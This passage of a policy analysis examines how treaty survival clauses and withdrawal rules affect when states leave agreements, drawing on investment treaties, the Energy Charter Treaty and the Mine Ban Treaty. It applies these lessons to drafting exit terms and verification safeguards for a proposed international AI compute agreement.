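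Wu's sample also has an unusually high share of unilateral exits. One side ended about a third of the treaties in it unilaterally, whereas the 176 exits that Huikuri and Shim counted are only about 6 per cent of all bilateral investment treaties. Its results may not apply to ordinary treaties, which most governments have left in place.

India could also have distorted the result, since a single change of policy there ended dozens of treaties. Wu reports that the results remained significant after leaving out the treaties in which India was the country receiving investment. But this solves only part of the problem, because Wu groups observations by pairs of countries when calculating standard errors. This treats Ecuador's exits from treaties with two different partners as separate decisions, although the same government may have made both at once. The true uncertainty is therefore probably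 larger than the table shows.

In the February version, six weeks after the January one, Wu made reputation the main explanation instead. Wu measured reputation by changes in a country's position in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking, and found that countries that had risen in the ranking were more likely to end treaties unilaterally. The regressions use between 121 and 138 observations. The table does not include clause length, so the February version does not retest the January finding.

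### Other explanations for exit

Arbitration claims are the most familiar explanation for exit. Wu cites a 2019 study by Thompson, Broude and Haftel, *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, which found that governments' efforts to reform their investment treaties were associated with the number and outcomes of the claims those governments faced. According to UNCTAD, investors had brought 1,463 known cases worldwide by the end of 2025, including 56 that year, about 80 per cent of which were against developing countries.

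A long survival clause should most discourage a government with this motive, although staying usually exposes it to more claims than leaving, as with the Energy Charter Treaty. Claims also cannot fully explain why countries end treaties. Wu points out that most countries that have faced claims have not ended any treaties, and that some countries have ended treaties after few or no claims.

A government may also need enough bargaining power to act on its dissatisfaction. *Withdrawing from International Regimes* (Huikuri 2021) examines how changes in the balance of power between treaty partners affect their treaties. As Wu summarises Huikuri's later work, a country that was weak when it signed can press for changes once it has narrowed the economic gap and built up enough expertise in its civil service. This fits India and Indonesia, whose economies had grown substantially since they signed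 many of their treaties. Huikuri's argument also suggests that a long survival clause will worry a government with good alternatives less than one that urgently needs foreign investment.

Domestic politics can affect a state's decision to withdraw more than any term in the treaty. Huikuri and Shim describe how Rafael Correa campaigned for the presidency of Ecuador by attacking the protections for multinational companies and promising to leave all of the country's investment treaties. The campaign and the start of the withdrawals helped him win a large majority in parliament. Because he had promised to leave every treaty, he was not choosing among them by the length of their survival clauses.

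McWarda and Park (2025), in *Play the Scramble, Avoid the Backlash?*, trace developing countries' exits from investment treaties to the parties in power at signing. They argue that left-wing parties are generally reluctant to sign, which helps them negotiate better terms. Right-wing parties accept treaties that are hard to leave because they want to lock in policies that favour business. As a result, they argue, countries stay satisfied for longer with the treaties the left negotiated. They test this with data on how governments formed, designed and left treaties between 1980 and 2020.

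If they are right, treaties with strict exit terms could end more often even if those terms deter exit. The governments that accepted strict terms would also have accepted other demanding obligations, giving later governments more reason to object to the whole treaty. Anyone who simply compared strict treaties with lenient ones would blame the exit clause for terminations caused by the other obligations.

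### What data would settle the question

Nobody has shown that lengthening a survival clause from, say, ten years to twenty makes a government more or less likely to leave. Drafters of an AI agreement therefore have no good evidence that making a surviving duty last longer would keep members in. They can more easily justify the extra years by what inspectors would learn during them.

A better study would start with the rate of unilateral exit for each clause length:

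exit rate = unilateral exits ÷ treaty-years in which a government could lawfully have left.

A treaty-year is one treaty in force for one year, so treaties that nobody ended would be counted for every year they were in force. If treaties with ten-year clauses had 30 exits in 10,000 treaty-years, their exit rate would be 0.3 per cent a year, and researchers could compare that with the rate for treaties with twenty-year clauses. They would need to calculate separate rates for endings by consent and for replacements, because a long clause might reduce one kind of ending and increase another.

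Many treaties let a government lawfully leave only in certain years, so researchers who counted every year as a chance to leave would mistake being unable to leave for deciding to stay. Of 2,519 treaties that Huikuri and Shim examined, only 78 allow exit at any time. Another 1,235 allow it at any time after an initial term, and 884 renew automatically unless a government gives notice within a limited window. Under the treaty between Oman and the Belgium-Luxembourg Economic Union, a government that misses the window is committed for another 20 years.

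They would also have to allow for the reasons governments chose long clauses, such as a democracy's distrust of a less democratic partner. If such partners were more likely to leave anyway, a simple comparison would make long clauses look useless or harmful. They would have to allow for a treaty's age too. According to UNCTAD, about 65 per cent of known arbitration cases relied on agreements signed in the 1990s, when ten-year clauses also became common. Governments may have left those treaties because of the claims, regardless of the clause.

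Researchers could reduce these problems by comparing treaties that the same country signed within a few years of each other, where the survival clauses differ in length because the country's partners started from different standard drafts. The country's politics and experience of arbitration would then be the same for each treaty. The partners' drafts might also differ in other ways, so researchers would need to control for the rest of the text.

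Much of the data needed to test whether longer clauses prevent exit already exists, but there have been few separate decisions to exit. UNCTAD publishes the text of most treaties and records how each one ended, and Huikuri and Shim have coded the exit terms. Suppose long and short clauses each cover half of all treaty-years, and long clauses cut the exit rate by 30 per cent. The 176 unilateral exits would then divide into about 104 under short clauses and 72 under long ones, a difference that would rarely arise by chance if every exit were a separate decision. But India, Ecuador and Indonesia made 121 of those exits, often many at a time. The remaining 55 would divide into about 32 and 23, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With so few exits, researchers could detect the effect reliably only if long clauses cut the exit rate by well over 40 per cent.

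## How survival clauses change the timing of exit

A surviving duty may do little to stop a government from leaving, but it can affect when the government leaves. If the duty runs for a fixed period after withdrawal, a state that leaves sooner is free sooner. The longer that period is, the earlier a government must withdraw to have no remaining duties by a particular date.

### Counting back from the day a state wants to be free

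Let F be the year by which the state wants to be free of every duty, T the length of the tail and n the notice period. The latest date for giving notice is

F − T − n.

Suppose F is year 12 of the agreement and n is one year. With no tail, the state can wait until year 11 to give notice. With a three-year tail it must give notice by year 8, and with a ten-year tail by year 1. With the Energy Charter Treaty's twenty-year tail, it would have to give notice nine years before the agreement began, so it could only be free in year 12 by never joining. Cutting the notice period to Finke's four months makes each of these deadlines only eight months later.

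Few governments have such a firm date in mind. More often they suspect they may want to leave one day, and they value membership in the meantime. Let b be the yearly value of membership, p the chance that the state will want to be free of a surviving duty, and c the yearly burden of that duty if it does. After the latest date for notice, each further year of waiting gains the state b but makes the duty end a year later, at an expected burden of pc. The state should leave early only if pc is greater than b.

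To illustrate how the tail's length matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that c is five times b, so the state leaves once p passes 20 per cent. Suppose also that p is 10 per cent in year 1, 25 per cent in year 4 and 50 per cent in year 8. With a three-year tail, the state loses nothing by waiting until year 8, so it gives notice then, leaves in year 9 and is free in year 12. With a ten-year tail, giving notice is already worthwhile in year 4, so the state leaves in year 5 and is free in year 15. With the longer tail, inspectors stay in the country three years longer, but the compute limit ends four years earlier.

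If the yearly burden of a duty is smaller than the yearly benefit of membership, the state has no reason to leave early, however long the duty lasts after withdrawal. This is probably true of keeping old training records. In the clause drafted earlier, the limits on a covered model run for four years from the date the state finished training it, so leaving early does not end them sooner. Most of the pressure to leave early would therefore come from the three years of inspections.

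### Governments that left early, and some that waited

Governments do receive advice to leave early. *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law*, a study for the European Parliament (2022), gives two reasons why Italy's early departure from the Energy Charter Treaty made sense, in a section headed "Withdrawal the sooner the better?" The treaty stopped covering new investments on the day Italy left, and the twenty-year survival period for existing investments began, so Italy's obligations to them will end in 2036.

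The study also recommends considering alternatives before leaving, such as agreeing to shorten the clause. Australia and Chile cut theirs from fifteen years to three when they replaced their investment treaty, and the EU's trade agreement with Canada cut the clause in the Canada-Poland treaty from twenty years to three. Shortening the Energy Charter Treaty's clause would be much harder, because all members voting on an amendment must approve it.

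Britain waited for the Energy Charter Treaty to be reformed. Its energy minister, Stuart (2024), told Parliament that the government was leaving because it saw no clear route to adopting a modernised version. He said withdrawal would end protection for new investments, but did not mention that existing ones would stay protected for twenty years. Britain's exit took effect on 27 April 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *UK withdraws from the Energy Charter Treaty*, so its survival period ends more than nine years after Italy's.

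The members adopted the reform in December 2024, while Britain was still in its notice period and could have cancelled its withdrawal. Britain left anyway, and its existing investments stay under the old terms. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Withdrawing from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2022) had warned that leaving could prolong the old rules, and that announcing withdrawal might encourage sceptical members such as Japan to block the reform.

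Ireland waited to leave the Energy Charter Treaty together with other EU members. When EU ministers backed a joint departure in May 2024, its environment minister said Ireland had long intended to leave but had to do so in a coordinated way, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister Ryan welcomes decision to withdraw from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2024). Ireland gave notice only in April 2026, so its survival period will end more than three years after France's. Waiting can make sense if leaving together weakens the survival clause. In *Is the Sun Setting on the Energy Charter Treaty?*, Uff and Stockford (2024) thought one-by-one departures had probably ruined the European Commission's plan to weaken the clause this way. That now looks too pessimistic, since nearly all EU members have since signed an agreement to set the clause aside among themselves.

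The twenty-year survival clause also gave opponents of leaving an argument. Two lawyers, Baldon and Braoudakis (2022), described it as one of the main objections to a coordinated withdrawal. None of the governments discussed here said it left early to start the countdown, so the Energy Charter Treaty is evidence that the advice to leave early exists, but not that anyone acted on it.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty (the Ottawa Convention) provides better evidence. It forbids its members to make, store, transfer or use anti-personnel mines. It has no survival clause, but one of its exit rules gives members a similar reason to leave early. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice unless the state is then engaged in armed conflict, in which case it remains bound until the conflict ends. A member that wants to be free of the ban during a war must therefore give notice at least six months before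 the war begins.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow within weeks. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) concludes that the five governments wanted to leave while they lawfully could, after seeing that Ukraine could not. This explanation fits the Baltic states' plans to lay mines only if fighting starts, because by then the treaty would no longer let them withdraw.

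The governments mostly cited the Russian threat. In its notice, circulated by the United Nations (2025), Finland referred to preparing for "long-lasting and large-scale warfare". A country also needs time to buy and store mines, so whatever the exit rule, it would want to leave before a war. But the rule did feature in the debate. The Wilson Center's *Debate Over Ottawa Treaty Resurfaces in Finland Amid Russian Aggression* reports that opponents of the treaty in Finland and Estonia were already pointing out that Ukraine could not leave. Estonia's parliament rejected withdrawal by 30 votes to 21 in January 2023, and the country gave notice two and a half years later.

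### What a state would do before leaving an AI agreement

A government planning to leave an AI agreement would also reconsider what it does in its last years as a member, because the survival clause would still cover what it trains, declares and buys before leaving.

A country planning to leave would have a reason to postpone its best training run. The limits would bind a model like Heron for four years if the country trained it with approval in its last year under the agreement, but would never apply if it trained the model the day after exit. Waiting a year would also shorten the run. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to a third each year, the run would take about 19 hours on 10,000 H100s instead of 56. The main drawback is going without the model for a year. A closing list of unfinished runs would not help, because this run would not have started. Verifiers might still notice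 if a country's developers, who usually apply for ten approvals a year, suddenly applied for none. That could mean that the developers have run out of money or that their government is about to leave.

A state has more reason to hide a site if inspections continue after withdrawal. If they continue for three years, a state that plans to leave in two years avoids five years of inspections by hiding a site, rather than two. But the site also has to stay hidden for longer. At the 10 per cent yearly chance of discovery used earlier for hidden breaches, the risk rises from 19 per cent over two years to 41 per cent over five. The state could avoid that risk by spreading 1,000 H100s over 63 rooms, none holding more than the 16 that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored. It could then bring the chips together after withdrawal, and inspectors would have no record of them.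 To guard against this, verifiers should keep a national total of chips in small clusters as well as a register of large clusters.

A survival clause could lead a state to buy chips earlier or later. A state with its own factories gains by delaying deliveries until the inventory has closed. If it owns 10,000 H100s, doubles its stock each year and takes delivery of the final year's chips only after exit, the inventory lists half of what it will own the next day. If 90 per cent of the listed chips keep working, as assumed earlier, they fall below 10 per cent of the state's capacity after 2.2 years, compared with 3.2 years without the delay. The clause should therefore also cover chips on order and finished chips in a warehouse.

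An importer has the opposite incentive. Members would refuse to sell it chips after it left, so it has to buy them beforehand, even though all of them will go on the list. Scher and colleagues foresee this stockpiling, and their draft would let its Executive Council cap the yearly production of AI chips. They worry more about a country that joins, builds a chip industry and then leaves, because a factory can supply new chips for many years. The draft is therefore stricter about sales of chipmaking equipment than about sales of chips.

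### Giving notice as a precaution

A state may also give notice before it has decided to leave, since it can cancel the notice until it takes effect. During Britain's departure from the EU, an adviser to the EU's highest court reasoned that since a state can leave a treaty unilaterally, it should also be able to change its mind unilaterally, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2018). The judges confirmed that Britain could cancel its notice on its own, under certain conditions. The DCU Brexit Institute's *The Brexit process and the revocation of UK’s intention to withdraw* explains that they left open what would happen if a state abused that right.

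The right to cancel a withdrawal notice is worth keeping. South Africa used it to stay in the International Criminal Court, and Hungary has reversed a decision to leave that court, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU Should Build on Hungary’s Recommitment to ICC* (2026). In an AI agreement, though, a nervous member could use the right to shorten the notice period in effect. With twelve months' notice, it could let eleven months and three weeks pass, cancel, and give a new notice the next day. If it kept doing this and an emergency arose at a random moment, it would have to wait about six months on average to leave, and sometimes only a few days.

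A state that repeatedly filed and cancelled withdrawal notices would not be free of inspections any sooner, because a cancelled notice does not start the period during which obligations survive withdrawal. But the practice would give other members less warning. If a dozen governments always had a notice pending, nobody could tell which of them intended to leave.

### Remedies and the incentives they create

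**Limits on repeated notices.** Suppose a treaty requires 12 months' notice, and a state that cancels its notice must wait 12 months before giving another. A state that repeatedly gives notice and cancels just before exit spends half its time with a notice pending, when exit is six months away on average. It spends the other half barred from giving notice, when the earliest exit is 12 to 24 months away, or 18 on average. Its overall average is 12 months, the same as for a state that never gives notice. In general, a notice period of n and a bar of m give an average wait of (n + m)/2, so the bar should be as long as the notice period.

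The bar also makes it riskier to cancel a withdrawal notice. A government that is still undecided in the last week of its notice period knows that cancelling will keep it in the agreement for about two more years, so it may leave to be safe. Drafters could apply the bar only to a second cancellation within, say, five years.

**Tails that shorten with good membership.** If the tail shrinks by one year for each year of membership, staying longer no longer delays the day the state is free. A tail that starts at ten years and shrinks to nothing would end in year 10 for everyone who left before then. It would also let a patient state leave in year 10 with no surviving duties at all, possibly when it had more chips than ever. A minimum of three years prevents that:

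| Exit takes effect in | Free with a fixed 3-year tail | Free with a fixed 10-year tail | Free with a tail shrinking from 10 years to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 12 | Year 10 |
| Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 15 | Year 10 |
| Year 7 | Year 10 | Year 17 | Year 10 |
| Year 9 | Year 12 | Year 19 | Year 12 |

The shrinking tail binds early leavers for almost as long as the fixed ten-year tail, but a state that wants to be free by year 12 can still wait until year 8 to give notice, as it could with a fixed three-year tail. The tail stops shrinking after year 7, so each further year of membership then delays the state's release by a year.

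Someone also has to decide which years count as good. If an admitted breach lengthens the time a state stays bound after withdrawing, members will admit fewer breaches, and a rival could make accusations to extend that time. It would be safer to count every year as good unless a tribunal has found a serious breach.

Listing the covered chips, sites and models on the day a state gives notice would stop it from shrinking the list afterward by selling or dismantling things. But the list would leave out anything added during the notice period, so the state would want to give notice just before its next big order. A better rule would cover everything the state held or had on order at any time from a year before notice to the day of exit. A government could still avoid this by planning its exit more than a year ahead, but few can be sure that early that they will leave.

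**Minimum membership period.** The Paris Agreement on climate change did not let any party give notice of withdrawal in its first three years. According to Finke, the United States decided to leave soon after the agreement entered into force. It did so once the three years were over, then rejoined and later gave notice again. The minimum period delayed the exit but did not change the government's decision. Japan likewise terminated the Washington Naval Treaty at the end of 1936, the earliest date that treaty allowed.

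A minimum period may also concentrate exits at its end, when every member must decide whether to stay. *Ending International Investment Agreements* treats the approaching end of the initial terms of more than 1,500 investment agreements as an opportunity to terminate them. Combined with a long tail, a minimum period mainly affects the decision to join. If a state can give notice only from year 5 and the tail lasts ten years, it cannot be free of its obligations before year 16. If an outsider started racing in year 2, members with no lawful exit would probably break the agreement. Drafters would therefore need an emergency exception, which any member that wanted to leave quickly would then try to use.

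The Mine Ban Treaty suspends exit during a crisis, but this rule did not secure Ukraine's compliance and probably hastened its neighbours' departure. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that Ukraine has violated the treaty by using anti-personnel mines since 2022 and receiving more from the United States in 2024. Unable to withdraw, Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, citing a fundamental change of circumstances. Delval and Rogers find that argument hard to sustain, because the treaty exists to restrain the use of mines in war.

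A similar rule in an AI agreement would give members a reason to leave at the first sign that an outsider was buying chips. A rival could also prolong a crisis to keep a member bound. It would do less harm to pause a withdrawal only once per notice, for at most 60 days, while verifiers finish an inquiry they have already opened. But a state with something to hide would then try to give notice before the inquiry began.

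Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that their draft leaves out, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A state could not escape such locks by withdrawing early, because the other countries could refuse to renew the licences at any time. Instead, it would want to stockpile unlocked chips before the rule took effect, or learn to make its own.

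### When early notice helps the other members

A tail also gives the other states more warning. Without one, the state that wants to be free by year 12 gives notice in year 11. With a three-year tail, it gives notice in year 8, so the others have four years to prepare for its departure or negotiate before its last duty ends. Inspectors stay in its data centres throughout. But the compute limit stops binding it in year 9 instead of year 12.

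Whether that is a bad bargain depends on why the state is leaving. A government that wants to train a forbidden model has little reason to time its withdrawal by when the surviving obligations end, and will leave when its chips and engineers are ready. The incentive to time withdrawal this way mostly affects governments that object to foreign inspectors themselves, and these are probably less dangerous. Even so, such a government or its successor would be free to train without limit from year 9.

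Other members may also use the warning to leave. Scher and colleagues fear that one withdrawal followed by a race could set off more withdrawals. In March 2025, the defence ministers of four countries jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Those four countries and a fifth all gave notice within eight weeks of each other that summer.

If the agreement lets members shorten a tail by consent, they can offer a shorter one to a state that gives notice early. In year 8, they could propose that the state cancel its notice, stay until year 11 and accept a tail of one year. It would still be free in year 12, and the compute limit would bind it for two more years, but members would give up two years of inspections after exit. Members should make such offers rarely, because other governments would soon learn to give notice in order to get one.
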